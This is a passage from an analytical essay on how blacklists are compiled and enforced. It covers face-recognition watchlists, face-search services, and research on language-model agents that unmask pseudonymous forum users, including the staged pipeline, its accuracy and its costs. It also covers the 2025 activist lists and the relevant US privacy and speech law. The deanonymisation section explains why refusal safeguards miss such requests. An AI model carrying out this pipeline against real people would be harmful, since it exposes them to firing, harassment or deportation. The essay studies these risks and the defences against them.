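where the approximation holds as long as N × m is far below 1. NIST gives the example of a casino that lists 500 known cheats and uses software with an m of one in a million. The false-alert rate is then 1 in 2,000, and with 10,000 visitors a day the casino should expect five false matches. Its staff would check each one by taking more photographs, comparing the faces themselves, and looking at the visitor's car and companions.

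An arena has more visitors and may have a longer list. Suppose that 20,000 people attend a game and the false-alert rate is 0.1%, which a list of 1,000 people would produce at the casino's value of m. The system flags about 20 strangers. If two listed people also attend and it catches both, guards receive 22 alerts, of which 20 are wrong, so recall is 100% but precision is only 9%. Precision is low even though the software is right about 99.9% of strangers, because there are 10,000 strangers for every listed person. If 200 listed people had come, the same software with the same threshold would have been right in about 91% of its alerts.

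An owner may find the system worth using even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose a guard earning $30 an hour spends three minutes on each of the 22 alerts. The checks cost $33 a night, or $16.50 for each listed person caught. In the example of the theatre and its reviewer, this would raise the total cost of excluding him from $51 to about $67, far below the $200 benefit. The 20 people wrongly flagged are embarrassed, but this costs the owner nothing unless one of them sues. If the guards turn people away without checking, the owner saves money and those 20 people lose their evening. Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches.

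Some groups are much more likely to trigger false alerts than others. NIST found that one algorithm, at a single threshold, gave a false alert for 1 in 16 women born in East Asia but only about 1 in 1,300 men born in Eastern Europe. Some of this 80-fold difference came from the test database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men, so the women had over five times as many people they might resemble. That leaves roughly a 15-fold difference due to the algorithm. NIST says some algorithms show little difference between groups, and advises users to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false alerts.

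False matches also usually pair people of the same sex and region of birth. NIST estimates that false matches across these groups are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely. People stopped by mistake will therefore tend to resemble those on the list. For example, a venue that listed mostly East Asian women would mostly stop East Asian women by mistake.

### Searching the web for a face

A watchlist can only be used to find people its keeper has already chosen. Public face-search services help the keeper choose whom to add. A user uploads a photograph of a stranger, and the service returns web pages with similar faces. The user decides which results show the same person and gets the name from those pages, for example from a staff directory or a local news story.

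Face-search services cost about as much as a streaming subscription. Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* (2023, last revised March 2026) lists the PimEyes plan that shows where each photograph came from at $29.99 a month. That plan allows 25 searches a day, according to the software directory TechShark. A competitor, Eyematch, charged $20.99 a month for up to 40 searches a day in May 2026, according to xpay's *Eyematch AI Pricing* (2026). A customer who used the full allowance would pay about 4 cents a search at PimEyes and less than 2 cents at Eyematch.

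Suppose a company has photographs of 200 people at a rally against it. At 25 searches a day, an employee could search for all of them in eight days on one month's PimEyes subscription, at 15 cents a face. If he spent five minutes on each set of results at $30 an hour, his time would cost $2.50 a face. Searching for all 200 would cost about $530, most of it for the time spent reading results. General Motors paid its detective agencies nearly $1 million, though they did more for it than identify people.

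The success rate of these searches is much less certain. *Paid face search engine finds photos from across the internet*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that *The New York Times* tried PimEyes on its own journalists and mostly got the right photographs, even when they wore masks or sunglasses or had turned away from the camera. Journalists are easy subjects because many of them have photographs on public websites, whereas a welder, for example, may have none. IAPP and Tools for Humans both say that PimEyes does not cover social media, although TechShark lists social networks among the sites it searches. If IAPP and Tools for Humans are right, someone who appears online only in friends' social media posts would be hard to find this way.

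### Naming the person behind an account

Researchers have known for years that a few facts can identify a person. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb. Their method needed data in a regular form, such as a table of ratings. Forum posts are not in that form, so someone had to read them, and that effort was rarely justified.

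Language models can do the reading. In their February 2026 study, Lermen and colleagues divide the task into four stages:

- To extract, a model reads everything an account has posted and lists the details that could identify its owner, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
- To search, software turns this summary into a set of numbers, much like a face template, and finds the known people whose summaries are most similar.
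- To reason, a model compares the closest candidates with the account and picks one or none.
- To calibrate, a model scores its confidence in each match, and the user discards the matches below a threshold.

The last stage offers the same choice as the threshold in face recognition, between finding more people and accusing fewer of the wrong ones.

The researchers first tested the simpler arrangement, in which an agent searches the web for someone who fits a summary of the account. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had identified themselves by linking to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames from the profiles but left details such as employers, schools and interests.

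The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, and it gave no name for 86. (The paper doesn't account for the remaining user.) At $1 to $4 a profile, each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6.

It did worse with users of the discussion site Reddit. Among 25 people who posted on academic forums, it named 13 correctly, at 72% precision. Among 36 who had asked for advice on their software careers, it named only nine correctly, at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues suggest the career posts contained fewer distinguishing details.

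One test drew on interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published with parts redacted to hide the scientists' identities. The agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research. It produced 11 names, nine of which the researchers judged correct after checking by hand. In a separate, earlier attempt, another researcher, Tianshi Li, had recovered six names from 24 of the interviews. Neither Li nor the researchers could be certain the names were right.

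A larger experiment worked in the opposite direction, from a known person to a hidden account, as an employer might do to learn what a job applicant writes under another name. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of them, while the best version of the older Netflix technique found 0.1%. Searching by similarity alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates. The paper also gives a figure of 33.0%, apparently for the same test, and doesn't explain the difference, but even that is hundreds of times the older technique's rate.

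At 90% precision, the share identified fell only from 68% to 55% as the number of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% with a million, though nobody has tested that.

How much a person had written mattered more. In a test with 9,781 Reddit users, researchers split each user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films mentioned. They matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision. The share rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film in both profiles to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. If this holds for other subjects, companies can most easily identify the critics who write about them every week, who are also the ones they would most like to unmask.

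Opening a new account may not help them much either. In another test, the researchers split each user's Reddit comments into an earlier and a later set, with a year's gap between them. The method matched about a third of the pairs, and 99% of its matches were correct.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and their posts may reveal more about them even after a program has removed the names. The models may also have seen some of the Hacker News and Reddit posts in training, but the researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because the models did better when allowed to reason for longer. They tested models from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better unless they refused such requests more often.

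### What 10,000 accounts would cost

At the study's prices, a company would pay $10,000 to $40,000 to try to identify the owners of 10,000 critical accounts. At the Hacker News rates, it would get about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones. Those rates apply only if the agent could find every account's owner, as in the test, where all 338 users had a LinkedIn page. Many real critics have no such page or never mention their work.

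Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this problem:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners can be found. T is the share of those owners whom the software names correctly, and W is the share whom it names wrongly. F is the share of the other accounts to which it still attaches a name. The formula also applies to the arena example, where two of 20,000 visitors are listed, so π is 0.0001. With T at 1, W at 0 and F at 0.001, precision is again 9%.

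The study didn't measure F for its web-searching agent. The last row of the table uses 7.4%, the rate at which the agent gave wrong names for the Hacker News users, on the assumption that it gives a wrong name equally often for unfindable owners.

| Assumption about the 10,000 accounts | Right names | Wrong names | Cost of each right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| As easy as the Hacker News profiles | 6,700 | 740 | $1.50–$6 |
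| As hard as the Reddit career profiles | 2,500 | 280 | $4–$16 |
| Only one owner in ten can be found, at the Hacker News rates | 670 | 740 | $15–$60 |

Most of the names in the last row are wrong. A careful user could avoid this by raising the threshold and accepting fewer names. In a simulation with the Reddit comments, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, a strict threshold would still find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. They note that estimates vary a lot when so few accounts have a match, so this result is rough.

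The company could instead check the names by hand. If an employee spent 20 minutes on each of the 7,440 names in the first row, at $30 an hour, the checking would cost about $74,000. That is more than the search itself, and the money would mainly protect 740 people who had never written about the company.

### Recognising a writing style

The agent in these experiments relied mostly on what people wrote about. A careful critic can leave out his employer and his city but may find it harder to change how he writes. Stylometry is the practice of inferring who wrote a text from features such as sentence structure and the use of common words, and several 2026 papers have tested whether language models can do it.

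Attempts to identify anonymous authors work best when someone has prepared a list of likely authors with samples of their writing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tries to narrow down who wrote an article. It was not very effective at listing likely authors when it relied on web search and its own knowledge. When it had a prepared database of possible authors, its shortlist of 20 included the real author 78.1% of the time, and a shortlist of 100 did so 93.1% of the time. That would still leave a theatre manager with 20 suspects for one anonymous review. It would be more useful to an employer who has emails from all its staff and wants to know which of them wrote a post.

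Without samples of the possible authors' writing, the models do little better than guess. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (October 2026) tested three open models by giving them a text and only the names of the possible authors. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three authors and 8.0% with 15, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for guessing. The test used ten texts per author, so 8.0% amounts to 12 right answers out of 150, compared with an expected ten from guessing.

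These figures are hard to compare because each paper uses its own texts and measure of success. *AuthBench* (2026), a shared set of tests in several languages, may help. Researchers who use it must report results separately by text length, and the shortest category, ten tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), is not much shorter than many forum comments.

### Defences

Lermen and colleagues did not release their code or data, because that would have made it easier to unmask real people. Their main results are therefore harder to repeat. They suggest that websites limit how many posts one user can download, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Companies that sell access to language models could also watch for attempts to identify people and train the models to refuse.

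The researchers are pessimistic about refusals, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. A request to summarise a stranger's interests could come from a marketing department. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether agents also reveal identities during harmless analysis that isn't meant to identify anyone, using a benchmark that varies the clues, the wording of the task and what the user already knows. If they do, a safeguard that checks only for bad intentions would miss those cases.

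Limits on bulk downloads could protect the public better than they protect a company's opponents. Matching one person against 89,000 accounts requires copying a large part of a forum, which the website's operators may be able to detect. But a company usually knows which accounts have criticised it, and naming the owner of one account requires only that account's posts, which anyone can read in a browser.

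Removing identifying details from a text sometimes prevents identification. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. But an editor had removed the details from those decisions, whereas forum users have to do it themselves in every post for years, and they cannot always delete what they wrote before they had a reason to hide.

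### What a list-keeper still has to pay for

Of the four steps in running a blacklist, sharing the list was already cheap when the builders' index ran on faxes and telephone calls. Choosing the names and recognising the people are now cheap too, at least where the targets have left enough traces. In the theatre example, identifying a pseudonymous reviewer would add $1.50 to $6 to a total cost of $51.

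Excluding people at a physical door is still expensive. If an arena's system produces 22 alerts and two are for people on its list, guards have to talk to all 22 and escort two out. If the list were ten times as long and ten times as many listed people came, the arena would have to pay for ten times as many ejections, whatever the software cost. Large lists are therefore most practical online and in hiring, where refusing someone takes almost no work.

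The other remaining expense is checking that a match is correct, which the list-keeper can choose to skip. An arena has some reason to check, because a wrongly ejected fan will complain and may be a good customer. But an employer with 50 applicants for a job loses almost nothing by rejecting one of them for a post that somebody else wrote.

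## Lists of opponents made by campaign groups and individuals

Campaign groups and individuals who have no jobs or premises to exclude people from also compile lists of their opponents, which they publish or send to employers and officials. In the cost condition, such a list-keeper pays for listing and identifying people (L and I), and somebody else pays to enforce the exclusion (E). In 1950, for example, the publishers of *Red Channels* left broadcasters to refuse work to the people it named. Three American campaigns from 2025 are recent examples.

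### Three campaigns

Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website with anonymous operators, profiles students and academics who, in its words, "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews". According to The Boston Globe's *Outside groups claim their lists guide ICE acts*, the operators had been collecting names for about a decade. By 2025 they had listed more than 5,000 people.

Betar US, a militant pro-Israel group founded in 2024, listed people it wanted the government to deport. On 29 January 2025 it announced that Mahmoud Khalil was on "our deport list" and that it had passed his details to several contacts, Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post*. Khalil, a Palestinian former graduate student at Columbia University, is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. Betar's spokesman, Daniel Levy, told Salon (2025) that the group found protesters through tip-offs and face recognition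 and had submitted hundreds of names. Some of the names belonged to naturalised US citizens, according to Massoud (2025), in *Pro-Israel groups give Trump administration names of student Gaza protesters*, although the government cannot ordinarily deport citizens.

The software engineer Eliyahu Hawila built the face recognition tool, NesherAI, at a company he ran from his Brooklyn apartment. In January 2025 a woman went to a New York rally against Israel with only her eyes showing between a mask and a headscarf. Days later her name, her employer and photographs of her whole face were circulating online, and Hawila's company boasted that its software had identified her. She faced no criminal charge, but pro-Israel groups said that her employer soon fired her. ABC News' *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation* reports that someone at her employer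 confirmed she had not worked there since early that year.

Levy said that some names on Betar's list came from NesherAI. A year later, in a settlement with New York's attorney general, Betar maintained that it had never used the software, according to JTA's *Militant pro-Israel group Betar US to halt NY operations after settlement* (2026). The two statements contradict each other. Hawila's account fits Levy's better, since he said in 2025 that he no longer worked directly with Betar but still sent it protesters' names.

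The third campaign lasted about two weeks. A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025, and within hours an anonymous website, Expose Charlie's Murderers, was collecting the names, employers and locations of people who had supposedly celebrated his death. The Daily Beast reported that the operators promised "the largest firing operation in history". They claimed to have received nearly 30,000 submissions, according to CNN's *Firing Wave Targets People Over Charlie Kirk Murder Posts* (2025), and later to have identified more than 60,000 people, according to Axios' *Thousands flagged online for cheering Charlie Kirk's death* (2025).

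RNZ (2025) found only a few dozen publicly visible entries, and few of the people listed seemed to be calling for violence, although the operators described all 30,000 that way. The site took in more than $30,000 in cryptocurrency in three days, changed its name to the Charlie Kirk Data Foundation and then disappeared. Its host, Epik, told Salon (2025) that it had removed the site because whoever registered it had given false information.

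Many people lost their jobs. By that November, Reuters had counted more than 600 people whom employers had dismissed, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined over comments on the killing. Nobody knows how many of them the website exposed, because activists and Republican lawmakers were also publicising posts. For comparison, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) cited counts of 22 academics dismissed in 2020, most for comments that others thought insensitive, and more than 160 people fired in 2024 over pro-Palestinian advocacy. The organisations counted in different ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of scale.

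### Naming people as a form of speech

Hawila defends his work by distinguishing the right to speak from a right to "escape the consequences of society". The argument is serious, because somebody who chants in a street or posts under their own name has chosen to address the public, and an opponent who repeats the words accurately is also speaking about public affairs. The operators of the Kirk site made a milder version of the argument when they compared themselves to an internet archive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Website ‘Charlie’s Murderers’ exposes Kirk’s posthumous critics*.

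Boycotts depend on the same freedom, because organisers need to name the people who break them. The leading American case is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants after local leaders failed to meet demands that included desegregated schools and black police officers. Volunteers known as store watchers stood outside the shops and identified black customers who went in. Organisers read out the names at church meetings of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and printed them in a mimeographed paper. Other residents called these people traitors and shunned them.

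A group of merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge ordered 130 defendants to pay $1,250,699. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that speech keeps its constitutional protection even though "it may embarrass others or coerce them into action", and that nobody could be liable merely for having been a store watcher. Attackers had fired shots at houses and thrown a brick through a windscreen, and the Court said that merchants could recover losses caused by violence or threats of violence, but not losses caused by persuasion or the fear of being ostracised.

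The Court's reasoning about the names did not rest on the boycott's cause, although the decision could be read narrowly because the Court stressed that the boycott sought equal rights guaranteed by the Constitution. The Court relied on an earlier case in which it had protected a community group's leaflets, handed out near an estate agent's home to shame him into changing his business practices, because the means were peaceful. If judges protected lists only when the cause was good, they would have to decide which causes are good. Canary Mission's pages and most of the Kirk site therefore have a strong initial claim to protection, whatever one thinks of their aims.

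The critics' best reply is that such lists can stifle debate. David Kaye, a free-speech scholar at the University of California, Irvine, told Michigan Public (2025) that people who celebrate political violence are wrong, but that a democracy cannot "clamp down" on argument over a dead man's legacy. This is a good reason for an employer to ignore such a list, but a weaker reason for a court to suppress one, since that would also restrict debate.

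### Unmasking by machine

The store watchers recognised customers who walked openly into shops in their own county, whereas software identified the woman at the New York rally even though she had covered her face. The NAACP, whose members read out names in Mississippi, had earlier won a right to keep its own members' names secret. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court stopped the state from demanding its membership list, because members whose names had come out had lost jobs and faced threats. That right applies only against governments, so it gives a masked protester no claim against Hawila.

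Software can also identify people from old images. A store watcher could name only the people he saw pass, whereas Hawila's tool worked through images from months of campus marches. Protesters who weighed the risk of going unmasked can therefore be named later, after the political climate has changed.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. If a watcher in Port Gibson confused a shopper with her sister, the shopper could say so at church, among people who knew them both. A person whom software has wrongly matched to a masked stranger has to prove that she was somewhere else, to an employer or an official who has never met her. If a group ran a tool on 300 masked faces, got a name for each and was right nine times in ten, it would report 30 people who had not been there. Hawila demonstrated NesherAI for a reporter by matching a fully masked protester to publicity photographs of a New York artist,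 after pausing several times to adjust the code. One match made that way does not show how often the tool is right.

People across the political spectrum defend unmasking. Amateur investigators used face searches to identify people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, some of whom had hidden their faces, and prosecutors acted on the results. Hawila said that the protester in his demonstration had assaulted him and that he would report her to the police. A law could allow people to give the police the name of a suspected attacker but forbid them to run a face search on a whole crowd. It would be much harder to write a law that stopped people from publishing a correct name once they had it.

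### From a profile to an arrest

Customers who broke the Mississippi boycott mostly faced their neighbours' contempt, whereas students on the 2025 lists faced action by the federal government. In July 2025 two associations of academics took the officials responsible for deporting student protesters to trial in Boston. The U.S. District Court (2025) described in detail how officials had used a private list in the deportation process.

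Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that his superiors told him in March 2025 to review the names on Canary Mission. He had not heard of the site, and in six years in his post nobody had asked him to examine protests. The office formed a "Tiger Team", moving analysts from counterterrorism, cybercrime and trade cases to review more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, and others came from Betar's website. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had said that spring that ICE was not "working with" Betar and had received no hotline tips from it. That may have been accurate, since analysts can read a public website without working with its owner.

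The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the people it reviewed. The Hill's *Student protesters selected for investigation drawn from pro-Israel website* puts the number of reports between 100 and 200. The report on Khalil, dated 6 March, recorded no criminal history. Its attachments included a Canary Mission article that called him a lead negotiator at a "pro-Hamas encampment". ICE sent a referral letter to the State Department on 7 March. The next day John Armstrong, a senior official there, relied solely on the report and the letter when he recommended that Secretary of State Marco Rubio declare Khalil deportable. Rubio agreed, and agents arrested Khalil that evening.

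Officials at each stage mostly trusted the stage before. Armstrong wrote in his memo on another scholar, Badar Khan Suri of Georgetown University, that his staff had found no further public evidence of antisemitic conduct and deferred to ICE's assessment. A private group's description could so reach a cabinet secretary without any independent check. The judge made no finding on whether Canary Mission's profiles were true.

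The evidence does not show that Canary Mission caused Khalil's arrest. He was a well-known spokesman who had given television interviews, and his file also contained news articles and social media posts. The site's influence is easier to see in the case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student from Turkey. Her dossier held her Canary Mission profile and an opinion article she had co-written for the student newspaper, according to The Tufts Daily (2025). JTA also reports that a federal judge tied one protester's detention directly to a Betar post.

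On 30 September 2025 the judge, William Young, ruled that the officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech to frighten others into silence. Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor and permanent resident who had not been arrested, told the court that fear had led her to cancel trips abroad and abandon an article about Hamas and Israel. In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the academics. He declined to issue a broad injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reported that he planned instead to have courts presume that any change to the immigration status of the associations' noncitizen members was retaliation unless the government showed a proper reason.

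The ruling restrained the officials but left Canary Mission free to keep publishing. The First Amendment also restrains public employers. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered the University of South Dakota to temporarily reinstate Michael Hook, an art professor it was trying to dismiss over a post about Kirk. The First Amendment does not bind private employers, so it did not protect most of the people whom those behind the Kirk site wanted sacked.

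### What the people named can do

Defamation law covers only false statements of fact. Everything Hawila's company published about the woman at the rally may have been true, in which case she has no defamation claim. Khalil did act as a negotiator, and a court might well treat "pro-Hamas" as an opinion about the encampment.

Rachel Gilmore, a Canadian influencer whose name came first on the Kirk site, has a better case on its face, because she says the site falsely accused her and others of celebrating the killing. But if the site showed her actual posts, a judge might say that readers could draw their own conclusions. As a public figure, she would probably have to prove that the operators knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. She would also have to find them, which could be hard because they gave false details even to their own host. John Henry Faulk did not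 have that problem when he won his libel suit in 1962, because his blacklisters' names and addresses were publicly known.

Laws against threats can apply to a list even if everything in it is true. In the 1990s anti-abortion activists ran a website called the Nuremberg Files that named doctors who performed abortions and crossed out the names of those whom gunmen had murdered. In 2002 a federal appeals court held, by six votes to five, that the site and related "wanted" posters could count as true threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. Few lists are published after murders that would make them read as threats. Stalking and harassment laws usually require repeated conduct towards one person, so they apply more easily to strangers who send abusive messages than to the publisher who prompted them.

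New York's attorney general, Letitia James, got further against Betar by using civil rights law. Her investigators found that the group had urged followers to bring weapons to protests, struck people wearing keffiyehs and threatened to put Jewish critics on lists for the Israeli authorities. Courthouse News' *Zionist extremist group Betar to shut down in New York* reports that one of its leaders wrote to an activist, "Of course we place Jews on lists." In a January 2026 settlement, Betar promised to stop encouraging violence, threatening protesters and harassing people for exercising their rights, with a $50,000 penalty for any breach within three years. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

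Most of that conduct falls on the unprotected side of the line the Supreme Court drew in 1982. James's office went further by finding that Betar's boasts about using face recognition to compile deportation lists were themselves designed to intimidate protesters, even though the group later disowned the boasts, according to LI Life Politics' *AG’s Office Settles with Zionist Group Labeled ‘Extremist’*. No court tested that theory because the case settled.

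Some states have passed laws against doxxing, the publication of personal information to expose someone to harm. Illinois has allowed victims to sue since 2024. A plaintiff must show that the publisher meant others to use the information to harm or harass her, and knew or recklessly ignored that she was likely to suffer death, injury or stalking. She must also have suffered harm as a result, and a serious financial loss is enough. The act exempts constitutionally protected speech and reports of crime to the police. California's law, in force since 2025, requires that the publisher intended to make the victim fear for her safety and aimed to cause imminent injury, unwanted contact or harassment by others. Courts can award up to $30,000 in statutory damages.

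These laws suit cases where someone posts a home address to an angry crowd, but they fit blacklists badly because losing a job is neither bodily injury nor stalking. A site that printed a critic's name and employer and asked readers to complain to the manager would probably not violate either statute, although CNN reported that publicising the Kirk posts had led to harassment as well as firings. Legislators could extend the laws to cover job losses, but the wider version would also apply to a union that names a strike-breaker or a customer who reports a shop assistant's racist post to the shop.

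Khalil is suing under a much older law, the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which Congress passed against conspiracies to deprive people of equal rights. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Khalil v. The Heritage Foundation et al* (2026), immigration authorities held him for 104 days, during which he missed the birth of his first child, and on 14 July 2026 he sued Canary Mission, Betar, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank) and several officials. Because the First Amendment restrains only governments, he has to show that officials were part of the conspiracy.

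His lawyers allege that officials "nearly automatically targeted" the activists on the lists (Fortune, 2026). The trial evidence fits that description poorly for Canary Mission's list as a whole, since more than 95% of the people reviewed never had a report written about them. It might fit better for noncitizens who had protested, because officials could not have deported citizens.

An agreement is harder to prove. Hatch's testimony shows that officials used the lists, but he learned of Canary Mission only when his superiors sent him to it, and officials can copy names from a website without consulting whoever runs it. Betar did say that it had handed names over, but it can argue that giving information to officials is petitioning the government, which the Supreme Court has protected even when the petitioner's purpose is to ruin a competitor. The defendants moved to dismiss the case on 3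 November 2026.

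## Whether biometric privacy law prevents blacklisting

Defamation and doxxing law could do little for the woman whom software identified after a New York rally, because both depend on what somebody published. Biometric privacy law applies earlier, when somebody turns a face into a template. If the law requires consent for that step, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it identified the person correctly, and the person does not have to prove why the company was looking for her.

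How well biometric privacy law prevents blacklisting depends on whose permission a company needs, who can sue, how much the company must pay for a violation, and whether it can avoid the rule by claiming a security purpose. Existing laws differ on all of these points.

### What the laws require

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the strictest American biometric privacy law, according to *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025), a guide for venue owners by the law firm Orrick. Rotman (2024), writing for the University of Cincinnati Law Review, calls it the most sweeping. Before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, a private company or individual must explain in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The act has no exemption for security.

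People can sue under BIPA without waiting for an official to act. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), parents sued a theme park that had taken their child's fingerprints, and the park argued that they had to show some additional harm. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case. A visitor in Illinois can sue after learning only that the cameras were analysing faces, whereas the British building workers could not sue until they learned about the cards.

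Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a court can award $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Until recently, each scan could count as a separate breach. Reginald Clay sued the Union Pacific railway for requiring him to scan his fingerprint to enter its premises. He counted about 1,500 scans, worth up to $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, however often a company repeats the same kind of scan.

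On 1 April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the new limit to cases already pending when it took effect (Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026)). Clay can now recover at most $5,000, the maximum for an intentional violation (Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*). Illinois courts could still disagree, since this is a question of state law.

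The change helps employers and sports teams most, because they scan the same people repeatedly, and does little for a theatre with a different audience every night. The most that a season ticket holder scanned at 41 games can claim from a team has fallen from $205,000 to $5,000.

Elsewhere the rules are weaker or leave enforcement to officials:

| Law | What a business must do before scanning visitors | Who can act on a breach | Highest penalty | Security exemption |
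|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2008) | Give written notice and get a written release | Anyone whose face it scans | $5,000 a person | No |
| Texas (2009) | Tell people and get their consent, which can be oral | The attorney general | $25,000 a violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Washington (2017) | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use | The attorney general | About $7,500 a violation | Yes |
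| New York City (2021) | Post a sign | Customers | $5,000 a violation | Hardly needed, since a sign is enough |
| Colorado (2025) | Get consent | The attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 a violation | Partial |
| European Union (2018) | Get explicit and free consent, or rely on a law that permits the scan | Regulators, and the person scanned | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | Only where the law provides one |

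The Texas attorney general has won very large privacy settlements. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in July 2024 over face recognition in users' photographs, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025 over several privacy claims, including one about biometrics. Neither case concerned keeping anyone out of a building. A banned lawyer in Texas would have to persuade the attorney general, an elected official, to sue the venue.

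Recent changes to state law have both loosened and tightened the limits on biometric scanning. The amended Texas law exempts AI systems that a business uses to prevent or investigate security incidents, harassment, fraud or other illegal activity. Suing an arena is not one of these, but an arena could now argue that its whole watchlist is a security measure, an argument it lacked in 2025. Colorado's rules, in force since July 2025, forbid a business to refuse service to someone who will not consent to a scan, unless it needs the scan to provide the service.

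### Why New York City's code failed

The biometric law that covered Kelly Conlon when guards stopped her at Radio City was New York City's. New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021) has two parts, described in its title as "requiring businesses to notify customers" of biometric technology and "prohibiting the sale" of biometric information, and neither requires consent.

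New York City Administrative Code's *Biometric Identifier Information* covers any physiological or biological characteristic that a business uses to identify someone, including a scan of face geometry, and applies to businesses including places of entertainment. But it required little of these businesses. From 9 July 2021, they had to post a clear notice near every customer entrance, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York City Enacts Biometrics Law for Food and Drink Establishments* (2021). A customer who found no sign had to give the business 30 days to put one up before suing.

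A banned lawyer who sees a sign disclosing face recognition can either leave or be caught. *Controversy illuminates rise of facial recognition in private sector* (Zahn, 2023) reports that the Garden's spokesperson said the company had always made its use of face recognition clear to guests. If so, it had done nearly everything that the first part of the code required.

Aaron Gross and Jacob Blumenkrantz, the two concertgoers who sued in March 2023, therefore had to rely on the second part. It forbids selling, leasing or trading biometric data, sharing it for anything of value, or "otherwise profit[ing] from the transaction" of it. They had no evidence that the Garden sold anyone's face data, so they argued that it profited indirectly. They said the Garden shared visitors' face data with an outside vendor, whose software picked out lawyers from firms that were suing the company, and guards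 turned them away. They argued that the threat of exclusion discouraged lawyers from bringing new cases, and that the money the company saved on litigation was a profit.

The Garden replied that the complaint did not allege a sale. In January 2024 James Cott, a magistrate judge, recommended letting the case proceed. He thought the allegations, if true, could show that the Garden had shared biometric data to profit by cutting its litigation costs, according to MediaPost's *Madison Square Garden Defeats Suit Over Facial Recognition*. The district judge in charge of the case, Lewis Kaplan, was not bound by the recommendation. He rejected it and dismissed the suit on 8 May 2024.

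Kaplan accepted that the company might have benefited, but he said the benefit came from its policy of excluding lawyers, "a broader program, albeit one advanced by biometric data sharing". The code banned profiting from a transaction in the data, not every benefit a business might eventually get from sharing it. *Madison Square Garden Owner Facing Class Action*, an article on ClassAction.org, reports that he still called the Garden's use of the data "objectionable". Biometric Update's *MSGE wins dismissal of biometric data privacy law allegations* reports that he saw the matching software as a tool like any other.

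Cott's reading has some merit. "Otherwise profit" looks like a catch-all, and saving money on lawyers benefits a company as much as earning the same amount from selling data. The claim that the ban saved money was also plausible. Donald Ingrasselino, the former security executive who later sued the company, looked for a lawyer in February 2024, while Kaplan was considering the case. He says three firms turned him down because they did not want to be banned, according to WIRED's *The Shocking Secrets of Madison Square Garden's Surveillance Machine*.

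Kaplan's reading fits the rest of the code better, though. The first part lets a business collect and use face data if it posts a sign, and businesses do so because they expect to gain from it. A supermarket that scans for shoplifters also saves money and probably shares the scans with a software vendor. If every such saving were an illegal profit, a sign would rarely be enough, and the first part would have little purpose. The Council's history also supports this reading. Constangy's *Fan challenges use of facial recognition at New York Mets’ Citi Field* explains that technology experts had warned the Council about companies selling customers' data to marketers without consent. The Garden was using face data rather than selling it, which is what the Council wrote the law to stop.

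The lawyer ban might have continued even if the concertgoers had won. Their claim depended on the company sharing data with a vendor, so the company could have run the software on its own computers and kept turning lawyers away.

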